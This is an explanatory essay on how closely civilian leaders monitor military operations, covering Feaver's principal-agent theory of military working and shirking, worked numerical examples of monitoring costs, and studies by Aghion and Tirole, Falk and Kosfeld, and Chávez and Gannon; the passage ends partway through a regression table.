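# How closely civilian leaders monitor military operations, and what it costs

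## What it means for civilians to monitor a military operation

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide when and for what purpose a state uses armed force, and that officers carry out those decisions. Democracies broadly accept this principle, but people agree much less on how closely civilians should monitor an operation once it is under way. A president can set an aim and leave the plan to the generals, as George H. W. Bush largely did in the 1991 Gulf War, or approve bombing targets one at a time, as Lyndon Johnson did over North Vietnam.

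Monitoring is everything civilians do to learn what the armed forces are doing and to keep them to their task. Some monitoring, such as choosing a commander carefully or reviewing results afterwards, leaves officers to make their own decisions. Monitoring becomes intrusive when civilians intervene in those decisions, for instance when a defense secretary rewrites a plan. The time, money and attention that leaders spend on any monitoring are its monitoring cost. Intrusive monitoring can also have an operational cost, meaning delay, lost initiative and worse decisions in the field.

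### The chain of command and the levels of decision

Authority over the armed forces is delegated, meaning that each level lets the one below it decide within stated limits. Voters delegate to a government, which delegates to the military. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Blankshain (2020) describes this arrangement as nested. In the United States, the last civilians in the line are the president and the secretary of defense. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn hold that no other civilian may properly give the military an order, in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers. Other officials may ask for information if the president or the secretary has given them that job.

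The chain of command under US law runs from the secretary of defense to a combatant commander, a general or admiral responsible for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as space operations. The commanders of forces in the field report to that officer, and ship captains and the leaders of squadrons and battalions report to them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, advises the president but commands no troops. Congress decides the size, equipment and organization of the forces, while the president and the secretary control strategy and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how troops may use force.

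Suppose a president wants to stop a government from arming insurgents across its border. Policy decisions cover whether to use force at all, what result would be enough, and how much risk of a wider war to accept. Operational decisions cover how to run the campaign, such as whether aircraft hit the air defenses or the rail yards first, and how many aircraft go. Tactical decisions cover a single engagement, such as the altitude of an attack or the choice of bomb.

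The scheme is harder to apply when a tactical choice is also a policy choice, as when a pilot's target is a bridge a mile from a third country's border and a stray bomb could bring that country into the war. Feaver and Kohn write that civilians recognize no fixed division between their decisions and the military's. Civilian leaders decide where the line falls on a given day, and it moves with the political stakes, technology, a president's personal interests and even the day's arguments on social media. Officers tend to expect a firm line and to call it micromanagement when a president crosses it. In Feaver and Kohn's view, presidents and defense secretaries may micromanage if they think it necessary.

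### The armed forces as an agent

Feaver's framework comes from economics. It treats civilian leaders as the principal, the party that assigns a task and answers for the result, and the armed forces as the agent, the party that carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may want something different from it. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's framework suits African democracies, illustrates the problem with a car mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs the car needs and depends on the advice of a mechanic who earns more from a longer list. Economists call this moral hazard. They use the term adverse selection for the problem of picking the right agent beforehand, when every candidate has reason to look more diligent than they are.

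Civilians and officers seldom disagree about whether the country should be safe, but, as Blankshain notes, they differ over the means. The preference gap is the difference between what civilians want done and what the military would choose to do. Some of it comes from their different jobs. Officers want to settle on a course early because preparation takes time, while the people around a president want to decide late and keep a way out. Feaver also writes that the military prefers overwhelming superiority on the battlefield and policies that do not needlessly risk its members' lives, wants autonomy, and has a sense of honor that inclines it to obey. Unlike a mechanic, who has no stake in where the customer drives, soldiers have a large stake in how their work is used.

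Officers' readiness to die gives them a moral standing that civilians find awkward to overrule, and Feaver thinks it strengthens the position of an officer who resists. Their expertise does too, because the military advises on the decisions it will have to carry out, and an officer who dislikes a proposed mission can inflate the threat or the number of troops required. Civilians also have a harder time selecting officers, since the temperament that wins battles may make for a difficult subordinate. Ordinary principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches misconduct can punish it. Feaver drops that assumption because the military is armed, and some armies have responded to attempts at punishment with a coup.

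Feaver argues that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong," even though expertise is ordinarily a reason to defer. Their authority rests on election and law, so it holds even when a general understands the matter better. A general may argue strenuously in private against a foolish order, but may not fight a different war once the civilians have decided, even if the general's judgment is better.

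### Working and shirking

Feaver calls it working when the military diligently does what civilians want, and shirking when it pursues its own preferences instead. Even an energetic officer can be shirking in this sense, although the everyday word implies laziness. In 1951, General Douglas MacArthur publicly pressed to widen the Korean War to China while President Truman was trying to keep it limited. By Feaver's definition MacArthur was shirking, and Truman dismissed him.

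Civilians want protection from enemies (a functional goal), and they want to stay in charge (a relational goal). On the first, Feaver asks whether the military is doing what they asked (and in the way they wanted, if they expressed a view), whether it is doing so to the full extent of its duty, and whether it is competent. On the second, he asks whether civilians make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, whether they decide which decisions to leave to officers, and whether the military avoids conduct that would weaken civilian authority in the long run. A campaign that achieves its objective can therefore still involve shirking, if commanders achieved it by settling a question that the president had reserved.

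Open disobedience is rare in the United States. Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, describes officers resisting more quietly by framing the options so that only one looks sensible, predicting dire consequences, leaking information, finding friends in Congress, or carrying out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Feaver would rather have officers obey a bad order. *Agency Theory* includes the line "The republic would be better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking."

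Civilians in Washington often disagree among themselves, which leaves open whose wishes count. Deborah Avant, another scholar of the subject, argued that when civilian leaders are divided, the military can play one off against another. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) examined three Air Force cases and found that the service did not reliably gain autonomy this way.

### Ways of monitoring, from light to heavy

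The least intrusive of Feaver's methods is an incentive built into the relationship. A company can give its managers a share of the profit. An army has no profit to share, but civilians can offer officers autonomy instead. Officers prefer light supervision, so the promise of it encourages them to do as the civilians wish. One example is the freedom commanders had over the plan in the 1991 Gulf War.

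Civilians choose who will command an operation before they can monitor it, and what they learn in choosing helps them predict how the officer will behave. Presidents nominate senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Jim Golby, in work that Blankshain cites, found that presidents of both parties appoint officers closer to their own ideology when their party controls the Senate, which suggests that they treat selection as a means of control.

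Third parties do some of the monitoring, with little effort from civilian leaders. Feaver calls these third parties fire alarms, and they include the press, defense think tanks, rival services and, in a conscript army, the draftees themselves. In 2010 a *Rolling Stone* article exposed open contempt for civilian leaders within the command of General Stanley McChrystal, who was running the war in Afghanistan, and President Obama asked for his resignation. Fire alarms are limited by what outsiders happen to see and care about.

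In what Feaver calls police patrols, civilians check on the military themselves through audits, inspections, compulsory reports and hearings. For example, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2016 that the armed services promoted their space specialists at lower rates than other officers and ranked space below aircraft, ships and tanks when they set budgets. Patrols are much more intrusive than alarms because officers have to answer questions they did not choose.

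The most intrusive methods limit in advance what civilians delegate to the military. Civilians can write the strategy, the operational plan or the rules of engagement, or forbid a particular choice. In 2013, the Air Force was short of money and proposed retiring its A-10 ground-attack aircraft to save an estimated $4.2 billion. The White House supported the Air Force, but Congress barred the retirement until a replacement was flying combat missions. Harnly found the restriction still in force eight years later. Most of the legislators who wrote to the Pentagon to oppose the plan had Air Force bases in their states or districts, so the case also illustrates civilians' right to be wrong.

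At the far end, civilians take back authority they have already given. They may hand the work to a competitor, as Congress did in December 2019 when, after long Air Force opposition, it created the Space Force and moved many of the Air Force's space tasks to it. Or they may do part of the work themselves, for example by planning operations in a civilian office or by approving targets, as Johnson did.

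Feaver's order is a rough guide. A one-sentence limit that a president sets beforehand ("no strikes across the border") may bother a commander less than a daily report, but forty pages of rules may leave the commander almost nothing to decide.

### Punishments, with monitoring among them

Watching matters only if something can follow from it. In *Armed Servants*, his book of 2003, Feaver argues that military obedience is never automatic. Officers weigh the chance that civilians will notice misconduct and the chance that they will then punish it. He groups the punishments under five heads:

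1. Intrusive monitoring itself.
2. Budget cuts and the loss of privileges, which suit a service that has exaggerated threats to get more money.
3. Forced departure from the service, including retirement at a lower rank, which reduces an officer's pension.
4. Military justice, with penalties up to dismissal and imprisonment.
5. Civilian action outside the law codes, from a private rebuke or loss of access to the leader up to Stalin's shooting of thousands of officers in the 1930s.

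He considers adding defeat in war as a penalty for bad civil-military arrangements but decides that wars are too rare for it to work.

Officers value autonomy, and close monitoring takes some of it away, so monitoring can be a punishment as well as a way to find out what they are doing. This makes real cases harder to interpret. A defense secretary who demands to see every target may distrust the general, may be punishing the general for something that happened last month, or may think the targets are politically dangerous, and the general cannot always tell which.

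### Huntington's alternative, and why Feaver rejects it

Most American officers learn a different theory. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians control a military best by leaving it alone in its own sphere, which he called objective control. He saw officers as professionals with expertise in managing violence, a responsibility to society and a shared professional identity. Civilians decide whom to fight, when, and what to spend, while officers decide how to fight and in return stay out of politics. "Politics are beyond the scope of military competence," he wrote, as quoted in a War on the Rocks essay. Huntington thought this bargain kept the military politically weak but strong in the field, and that civilian intrusion would damage both results.

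Feaver's main objection to Huntington is historical. Huntington believed that the United States could not prevail in the Cold War unless civilians respected the military's sphere and American society grew more conservative. Feaver finds that neither happened. Civilians "habitually intruded into the military realm," in the words of the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, and the officer corps became more political. Society moved toward civil rights and a larger welfare state, and the United States prevailed anyway. This is strong evidence against Huntington's claim that objective control was necessary, but weaker evidence that intrusion helped, since the United States could have prevailed despite it.

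A second objection is that Huntington's argument is circular. He relied on professionalism to produce obedience, but he also defined a professional officer corps as one that stands ready to obey any legitimate civilian government. *Agency Theory* notes this circularity and a possible way out. If officers obey because they receive autonomy in exchange, Huntington's bargain becomes one of Feaver's incentives, and someone has to check that the officers are keeping their side of it. Kohn adds that objective control may keep officers out of politics only by giving civilians less say over military affairs.

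None of this proves that closer supervision wins wars. Eliot Cohen's study of leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill shows that deep civilian involvement in military decisions can go well, but Blankshain points out that Cohen chose those cases because it had gone well. She also discusses Risa Brooks's finding that heavy oversight can cut off the candid talk between civilians and officers that strategy depends on.

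Feaver has moved some way toward the other side's concerns. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), he wrote that neither Huntington's model nor that of the sociologist Morris Janowitz, who wanted officers to share their society's values, was attractive after the Cold War. Looking back on that article in *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) judged that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice." Thirty years of American experience had shown him how much depends on norms, and how hard civilians' right to be wrong is on the professionals who must live with it. His framework had always assumed that officers see themselves as the civilians' agents and accept that civilians may punish them. Monitoring and punishment depend on that acceptance, and Feaver doubts that they can create it.

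## Working out whether close monitoring is worth its cost

Feaver analyzes monitoring as a game, meaning a situation where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The game covers officers who accept that civilians may command and punish them. He set it out in a 1998 article, *Crisis as Shirking*, and developed it in the fourth chapter of *Armed Servants*.

Economists who study principals and agents disagree about what to do when an agent's aims differ from the principal's. *Agency Theory* reports that some recommend the best monitoring available, while others think monitoring is inefficient and would rather bring the agent's preferences closer to the principal's. Feaver sides with neither camp. In his game-theoretic model, both the gap between civilian and military preferences and the closeness of monitoring affect what the military does.

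### The order of moves

The president in the earlier example wants to stop a government from arming insurgents across its border. She has ordered air attacks on the rail yards the weapons pass through and told the general to leave the air defenses alone for now, because they are close to a third country. The general would rather destroy the air defenses first, since they endanger the crews.

The civilians first decide whether to monitor intrusively, based on what it would cost them and how they expect the general to behave. The general sees how closely they are watching, then chooses to work or shirk. The general might shirk by sending a token force to the rail yards and reporting that the air defenses made a larger one impossible.

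The civilians cannot see that choice directly. A poor result at the rail yards may come from a halfhearted effort or from bad weather, and the general knows which. Close monitoring makes the civilians more likely to find out. If they learn that the effort was halfhearted, they still have to decide whether to punish the general. The general cannot be sure that they will, because punishing a senior officer in the middle of a campaign hurts them politically.

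The general compares the gain from shirking with the penalty, weighted by the chances of being caught and punished. The gain grows as the general's preferences move further from the civilians'. The civilians anticipate this comparison when they choose how to monitor.

### A simplified version with numbers

The version below is a simplification, and its numbers are invented. Feaver's own model has more payoffs. Suppose that civilians who watch closely detect shirking with a chance of 0.8, and civilians who do not, with a chance of 0.2. Once they detect it they punish with a chance of 0.5, and the penalty costs the general 10 points. The general works if

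gain from shirking ≤ chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty.

The right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 under close watching and 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 under light watching. Three generals with different gains from shirking behave as follows.

| Gain from shirking | Under light watching | Under close watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | works | works |
| 3 | shirks | works |
| 5 | shirks | shirks |

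Close monitoring is wasted when the general's gain from shirking is 0.5, because the general would do what the civilians want anyway. When the gain is 3, monitoring changes what the general does, so it is worthwhile if the civilians lose less from monitoring than they would from the shirking.

Close watching does not deter the general who gains 5 from shirking, so it is worthwhile only if the civilians can use what they learn to correct the harm. Suppose the shirking does them 2 points of harm and they can undo all of it when they catch it. Light watching catches it with probability 0.2 and saves them 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while close watching catches it with probability 0.8 and saves 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Close watching is therefore worth up to 1.2 points more than light watching. If they learn of the shirking only after the bombs have fallen, close watching is worth nothing.

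### Why distrust and cheap monitoring both lead to closer watching

Civilians rarely know how much a general would gain from shirking. Suppose they believe the gain is either 0.5 or 3, and that shirking would cost them 2 and they could not undo it. The expected benefit of close monitoring is then 2 multiplied by the chance that the gain is 3. If they put that chance at 0.1 for a commander they trust and 0.6 for one they distrust, close monitoring is worth 0.2 for the first and 1.2 for the second. If it costs 0.5, they closely monitor only the commander they distrust, as Feaver predicts.

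The prediction about cost follows from the same comparison. If the cost of watching closely falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the civilians watch the trusted commander too, since 0.1 is less than 0.2. Nothing about the commander has changed, so an officer who takes the new attention as a sign of lost confidence could be wrong.

The prediction about distrust holds only up to a point. As civilians come to think that the gain is closer to 5 than to 3, close monitoring loses its power to deter. In the example, they may then reasonably monitor less than before or replace the general.

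Civilian leaders could also save money by closely watching only some operations. If the general with a gain of 3 cannot tell which ones they are watching closely, they need to watch only two in three. The average chance of detection is then 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, which is just enough to deter. Suppose close watching costs 2.5 points per operation. Watching every operation would cost more than the 2 points lost to shirking, but watching two in three costs about 1.7 on average. This is hard to keep up because the civilians find nothing when the checks deter the general, so each check seems pointless at the time. Once the general suspects that they have stopped checking, he or she starts to shirk.

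Officers can respond to closer monitoring in ways that this game leaves out. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that officers who saw their autonomy disappearing would bargain tacitly over how many resources the president committed to a crisis. New technology, above all live video, was lowering the cost of monitoring at the time. In the example, the general might stop trying to evade the president's limits and instead say that the mission needs three times as many aircraft. The preference gap is as wide as before, but the argument now happens before the operation starts.

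### How much the chance of punishment matters

The chance of punishment matters as much in the formula as the chance of detection. If the chance of punishment falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold under close monitoring drops from 4 to 1.6, and the general with a gain of 3 shirks despite being closely monitored.

According to Mackubin Owens's Ashbrook Center essay, Feaver explains a change in American civil-military relations roughly as follows. During the Cold War the preference gap was wide, but officers worked because intrusive monitoring had fairly few drawbacks and they thought punishment likely. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur did much to form that expectation, because an unpopular president had removed a popular hero. In the 1990s the gap grew wider. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more powerful, and the popular Colin Powell held the post.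 President Clinton had an awkward relationship with the military and seemed unlikely to punish anyone. Officers shirked even though civilians were monitoring them intrusively.

The explanation fits, but it is hard to test. Nobody can observe what an officer gains from shirking or how much punishment he expects, so an analyst has to infer both, partly from the behavior they are supposed to explain. Even how closely civilians monitored officers is open to dispute. Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later writes that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. If civilians were hardly watching, they could have restored discipline by watching more, but if they were already watching closely, they needed officers to believe they would be punished.

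Feaver's game leaves open what makes punishment likely. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) looked for an answer in MacArthur's conduct under Truman and Powell's part in defeating Clinton's plan, in late 1992 and early 1993, to let gay people serve openly. They thought both cases were insubordination beyond serious doubt, but Truman punished MacArthur and Clinton did not punish Powell. They conclude that civilians punish when the issue matters enough to them and the military supports the punishment. Truman had that support, since the Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should be removed. Two cases with different outcomes can suggest this theory but cannot separate the effects of its two factors.

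The second factor complicates civilian control. If a president needs other officers' support to punish an officer, punishment is least likely when the whole officer corps shares the offender's view. A wide gap between civilian and military preferences would then both increase the gain from shirking and make punishment less likely.

### Intrusion as a penalty

Intrusive monitoring, which Feaver counts among the punishments, also burdens the civilians who impose it, so they have an incentive to threaten it without carrying it out. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared (2010) show mathematically how such a threat can still be credible. They model a government that relies on a local agent, such as a warlord or a client state, to prevent riots or cross-border raids. The government cannot see how hard the agent tries, and disturbances sometimes happen even when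 the agent does its best. The government can intervene by force, which hurts both sides, but it cannot commit to this in advance.

In the best arrangement the two sides can sustain, periods of cooperation alternate with periods of costly intervention. The agent tries hard because a disturbance may bring intervention. The government would rather not intervene, but if it failed to even once, the agent would stop trying in every later period of cooperation. Because the agent is trying, the interventions punish it for bad luck. A general who loses autonomy after a mission fails for reasons beyond anyone's control may be in the same position, and the civilians may know that the general did nothing wrong.

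The comparison with officers is loose, because intervention in this model means soldiers in the street and gives the government no information. The model still complicates Feaver's prediction about cost. Padró i Miquel and Yared find that when the government's cost of using force falls, interventions become harsher but also shorter and less frequent, since a harsher penalty deters even if the government uses it less often. When the cost of intrusion falls, civilians should intrude less if they do so only to punish, but more if they do so to find out what is happening.

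Civilians who always watch closely can no longer threaten to do so as a punishment. Suppose losing autonomy in later operations accounts for 3 of the 10 points of penalty in the example. A general who is always closely watched has no autonomy to lose, so the penalty falls to 7 and the threshold under close watching falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 7 = 2.8. The general with a gain of 3, whom close watching used to deter, now shirks.

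### Adding the operational cost

So far we have counted only what monitoring costs the civilians who do it. Feaver's basic prediction and much of the economic theory also include only this cost. Zhu (2019) describes earlier models in which better monitoring never makes the outcome worse, so the principal only has to weigh the benefit of information against the cost of acquiring it. In his own model, however, monitoring is private and better monitoring leads to a worse outcome.

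Operational cost has a simpler effect. Suppose the general with a gain of 3 would lose the civilians 2 points by shirking. Suppose also that close monitoring does 3 points of harm to the operation, because attacks wait for approval and planners stop proposing anything unusual, and that the monitoring cost falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

At the old monitoring cost of 2.5, civilians who count only that cost won't watch closely to prevent a loss of 2. They leave the general alone, the general shirks, and they lose 2. At the new cost of 0.5, they watch closely and the general works. Their total loss is now 3.5, made up of the 0.5 they spend on monitoring and 3 of harm to the operation. The lower monitoring cost has left them 1.5 points worse off, but it looks like a success by their measure because the general is doing as they asked.

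Civilians who counted both costs would watch closely only if the costs added up to less than the harm from shirking. In this example, they would not watch closely even if monitoring were free. Checking two operations in three would not be worthwhile either, since it would cost two-thirds of 3.5, or about 2.3.

A leader might leave out the operational cost because it is harder to see than the monitoring cost. The leader bears the monitoring cost directly, as hours in meetings, while the operational cost falls on people far away. Some of it consists of things that never happened and so are not reported to the president, such as a plan that a staff did not draw up because it expected a refusal.

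How much close monitoring hurts an operation also depends on which decisions the president reserves. Reserving the decision to attack the air defenses near the border may add a day to a campaign of several weeks. But if she reserves the decision to fire on a truck that will be under a bridge in ten minutes, the truck will usually get away.

### How control weakens the incentive to find out

Close monitoring can harm operations by causing delay. Officers who expect civilians to overrule them also have less reason to work out what should be done. The standard account of this effect is an economics paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A president who has the right to choose a plan but knows too little to judge it will approve what the general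 recommends, so the general has the real authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some would be disastrous, so neither will choose blindly. Each can put effort into learning which is which. Write E for the chance that the principal learns the answer and e for the chance that the agent does. The principal gets a benefit B from her favorite project and, on average, only a fraction α of B from the agent's favorite. The closer their preferences, the nearer α is to 1. If the principal knows the answer, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent knows, she accepts the agent's recommendation. Before the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect

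E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The agent's effort, e, affects the outcome only when the principal has not found the answer herself, which happens with probability 1 − E. If b is the agent's benefit from his preferred option, a small increase in e raises his expected benefit by (1 − E) × b per unit. When the principal investigates more, this gain shrinks, so the agent makes less effort.

Suppose, for example, that B is 10 and e always equals 1 − E, which holds under one simple choice of effort cost. If the agent's preferences are close to the principal's (α = 0.9) and she has a 0.2 chance of learning the answer, her expected benefit is 7.76. If she investigates harder and raises that chance to 0.5, her expected benefit falls to 7.25, even if the extra investigation costs her nothing. If the agent's preferences are far from hers (α = 0.3), the same change raises her expected benefit from 3.92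 to 5.75.

So distrust is a good reason to interfere in this model, as it is in Feaver's, and interfering with a trustworthy agent can be harmful even when it is free. But if the principal had a 0.8 chance of learning the answer herself, she would expect 8.36 with the trustworthy agent, more than at either lower level, because she would seldom need him. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that a principal should keep decisions on matters she knows very well. In this example the president does worst at the middle level, where he knows enough to discourage the staff but too little to replace it.

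Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from ordinary monitoring. In the usual model, both sides know beforehand what the wrong action is, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes the agent behave better. In theirs, nobody knows the right action until someone works to find it, and more interference makes the agent try less. They also find that a principal who becomes busier, and so finds it harder to investigate, may end up better or worse off, because she loses control but the agent shows more initiative. The effect of easier monitoring is also uncertain, because she gains control but the agent shows less initiative.

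A military operation contains both kinds of problem. Some questions have a known right answer, such as whether aircraft crossed a border that the president had closed to them, and checking the answer does little to discourage thought. Planners have to discover the answers to others, such as which rail yard matters most and how to reach it with the fewest losses. Civilians who approve every target are often supervising both kinds of work at once.

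Control can also keep the principal from learning what the agent already knows. In the same model, the agent may have information that would help the principal investigate. If she can overrule him, he shares it only if he expects her decision to turn out better for him than if she didn't know. When their preferences are far apart, he keeps quiet. Risa Brooks found that heavy oversight can stop candid talk between officers and civilians, as one would expect if generals reason this way, although they may also keep quiet simply to avoid a quarrel.

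Under a middle course that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without asking first, and the principal may stop the action afterwards, though stopping it has drawbacks. She will step in only when she finds that the loss is large, so the agent keeps much of the incentive to think. This suits a campaign of many attacks better than a single attack, because civilians can call off the remaining attacks but cannot undo one that has already happened.

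The loss may also build up over careers. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2020), in *Public-Sector Personnel Economics*, apply the idea to civilian government agencies, where politicians cannot make a binding promise not to meddle. Employees who care about policy acquire expertise partly because they hope to use it. If politicians shut them out of decisions, they stop learning, or they leave for private employers if their skills are in demand there. In an army, one president's interference might leave a later president with staff officers who never learned to plan a campaign. Cameron and colleagues deduce their result from a model, and how far it applies to officers is an open question, since they have stronger reasons than most officials to stay and to study.

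### The hidden costs of control

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model weighs his own gains and losses and doesn't take offense at being controlled, as people often do. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006) measured how much that reaction can cost the principal in a laboratory game played for money. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

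An agent who cared only about money would give nothing when left free and exactly the minimum when the principal imposed one, so a principal facing such agents should always impose it. But most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum than when left free. When Kosfeld and Falk asked how the decision had felt, most of those who had given less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

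Whether control benefited the principal depended on how strict it was, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose some agents are selfish and give as little as they can, while the others would freely give 25 points but drop to the minimum if the principal imposes one. Each point given is worth two to the principal. A minimum of 10 therefore gains her 20 points from each selfish agent and loses her 30 from each generous one, so she benefits only if more than 60 percent of agents are selfish. A minimum of 20 gains her 40 and loses her 10, so she benefits if more than 20 percent are selfish. The weaker minimum does worse because it offends the generous agents and extracts little from the selfish ones.

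In later experiments, the hidden cost often disappeared when the two sides had agreed on the minimum beforehand or when the minimum bound both of them. Officers who helped draft the rules of engagement may therefore resent them less than officers who received the same rules from Washington without discussion.

How much of this carries over to a war is uncertain. The players were strangers with a few points at stake, while an officer has an oath, a career and the lives of a unit to consider, any of which might outweigh an insult. An officer also has far more ways than a laboratory player to do exactly the minimum. Still, the players' complaint is close to the one officers commonly make about micromanagement, and it points to a cost that Feaver's basic calculation omits. Close monitoring can widen the preference gap it is meant to contain. If it raises a general's gain from shirking from 0.5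 to 3, close monitoring becomes necessary, and the civilians cannot tell that it was unnecessary before.

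## Finding out why leaders monitor closely

In Feaver's model, civilians monitor closely because they suspect that officers' goals differ from their own. A leader may also doubt the officers' competence, know something they do not, or fear that voters will blame her if the operation goes badly. Any of these reasons can lead to the same phone calls and rewritten plans. To tell the reasons apart, an observer has to look at which decisions the leader watches, when she watches them, and what would make her stop.

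A leader's reason for monitoring closely affects what the leader could do instead. A president who distrusts a general's aims can appoint another general, but that would not help a president who monitors out of worry about the next election.

### What would point to each reason

If the president in the earlier example fears that the general's aims differ from hers, she should watch the choices on which they have disagreed, such as whether to attack the air defenses. She has little reason to check how the aircraft reach the rail yards. She could relax with a general who agreed with her, but a run of well-flown missions would not reassure her, because she never doubted the general's skill. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood 2026) describes a Cold War case of this kind. The Air Force was told to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it drew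 up plans to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union because it preferred that kind of war. Those plans may have been excellent, so a check on competence alone could have missed the problem.

A leader who doubts the officers' competence should seek second opinions, and should watch difficult or unfamiliar tasks even when everyone agrees on the goal. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt came to prefer the British chiefs' advice to that of his own chiefs because more staff studies supported it. Wood thinks the American chiefs had made too little effort, and that Roosevelt could not see this until he had another staff to compare them with. Their work would have looked much the same to him if the problem had been inexperience. But the American services began to produce competing studies when they saw their influence shrinking, which suggests they could do the work once they had a reason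 to.

Private information should produce a different pattern. Suppose the president is negotiating secretly with the third country near the air defenses. She would forbid attacks there no matter who was in command, and the limit would seem arbitrary to officers who did not know about the talks. She would not need reports on how hard the crews were trying, and she could lift the limit when the talks ended. If the archives open, historians may recognize this motive long before the officers do.

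A leader's wider responsibilities can have a similar effect even when nothing is secret. Chávez and Gannon (2023), in *Fighting in the War Room*, quote Barack Obama's memoir on a conversation with General David Petraeus, who had commanded US forces in Iraq. Obama told Petraeus that he would also want to finish the mission if he were in the general's place, but that a president had to look at a bigger picture.

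A leader who fears blame should watch most closely when she is politically weak, and should care most about whatever would look worst in the news, especially deaths among her own troops. She would supervise the same general on the same mission more closely just before an election than just after it. Chávez and Gannon cite the political scientist Andrew Payne's account of how Obama decided how many troops to leave in Iraq. Obama would accept fewer troops as the 2012 election approached. General Lloyd Austin first proposed 20,000 to 24,000, then 19,000, 16,000 and 10,000. When the figure reached 8,000, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned the president in a memo that the mission could not succeed. The White House then considered 3,000 and finally left no residual force.

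Other explanations fit these events too. Obama had campaigned in 2008 on ending the war, so he and the generals had different aims from the start. An agreement the Bush administration signed with Iraq that year required American troops to leave by the end of 2011. A better test of the blame explanation would compare presidents who face another election with those who cannot run again.

### Feaver's test: the Cold War and the 1990s

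Feaver's own evidence in *Armed Servants* is a comparison of American civil-military relations in two periods. Mackubin Owens summarizes the values in a 2003 Ashbrook Center essay, which he wrote partly to defend Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's close supervision of the military.

| | Cold War | 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference gap | Wide | Wider |
| Cost of intrusive monitoring | Fairly low | Owens gives no value |
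| Expected punishment | Fairly high | Low |
| Civilian monitoring | Intrusive | Intrusive |
| Military response | Worked | Shirked |

The missing value probably did not rise, since new technology was making operations easier to monitor, as Coletta and Feaver pointed out. Civilians monitored intrusively in both periods, so the comparison cannot show whether distrust makes them watch more closely. It tests how officers respond to the same kind of monitoring when the other values change.

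The Cold War value for punishment depends heavily on Truman's dismissal of MacArthur. According to War on the Rocks, the dismissal seriously damaged Truman's popularity, and crowds burned him in effigy. Officers could conclude that a president willing to accept that backlash might punish anyone. The Obama administration treated McChrystal more gently in 2010. It let him retire as a four-star general although he had not held the rank long enough to qualify, which spared him retirement at a lower rank, one of the penalties on Feaver's list.

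Still, one event in 1951 is weak evidence for what officers expected over the next four decades. Letters, diaries or surveys in which officers said what they thought would happen to someone who resisted a president would be better evidence, because scholars would not have to infer those expectations from how the officers behaved. Scholars could also measure the preference gap directly by asking officers and civilians the same policy questions before a dispute began.

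A rival theory also fits both periods. According to *Agency Theory*, Michael Desch argued in 1999 that civilian control is weakest when a country faces the least threat. The Soviet Union was gone by the 1990s, so Desch's theory predicts more trouble with the military in that decade without any change in expected punishment. Comparing the two periods can't show which explanation is right, because the threat, the preference gap and the expected punishment all changed at about the same time. Comparing presidents within the Cold War could be a better test. If Feaver is right, officers should have obeyed less under presidents who seemed unlikely to punish them, even though the Soviet threat stayed much the same.

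### Presidential disapproval and the means of force

Chávez and Gannon studied many operations for signs that leaders feared blame. In *Hamstrung* (2023), written for a general audience, they explain that scholars usually attribute the American preference for high technology in war to the armed forces, and they argue that politicians contribute to it as well. They expect a president who is losing public support to favor high-tech force because it exposes fewer troops to danger and makes it easier to control what the public learns. It also gives civilians more control over the operation, since a president can order a particular missile strike but cannot direct how soldiers enter a city.

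They used data on about 250 US military operations between 1989 and 2021, which record whether each one involved ground troops, paramilitary forces, close air support (aircraft attacking near friendly troops), aerial bombing, cruise missiles or drones. They ranked these means in that order, from the most politically risky to the least. Drones came last because an operator can call off a drone strike but cannot recall a cruise missile. They then gave each operation three scores, based on its combination of means, its riskiest means, and a weighted average of all its means.

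The main explanatory variable was the percentage of Americans who disapproved of the president in the month before the operation. The controls included American casualties, terrain, distance from US bases, whether allies took part, and how far into a campaign the operation came. Each president had his own baseline, so the analysis mostly compares a president's more popular months with his less popular ones.

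The table gives the change in the score for each extra percentage point of disapproval. A negative number means higher disapproval went with higher-tech, less risky force. The second column compares operations within the same campaign, and the third uses a multilevel model, which allows for similarities between operations in the same campaign.

| Score | Basic model | Within campaigns | Multilevel model |
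| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination of means | −0.030 | −0.035 | −0.042 |
| Riskiest means | −0.044 | −0.049 | −0.068 |
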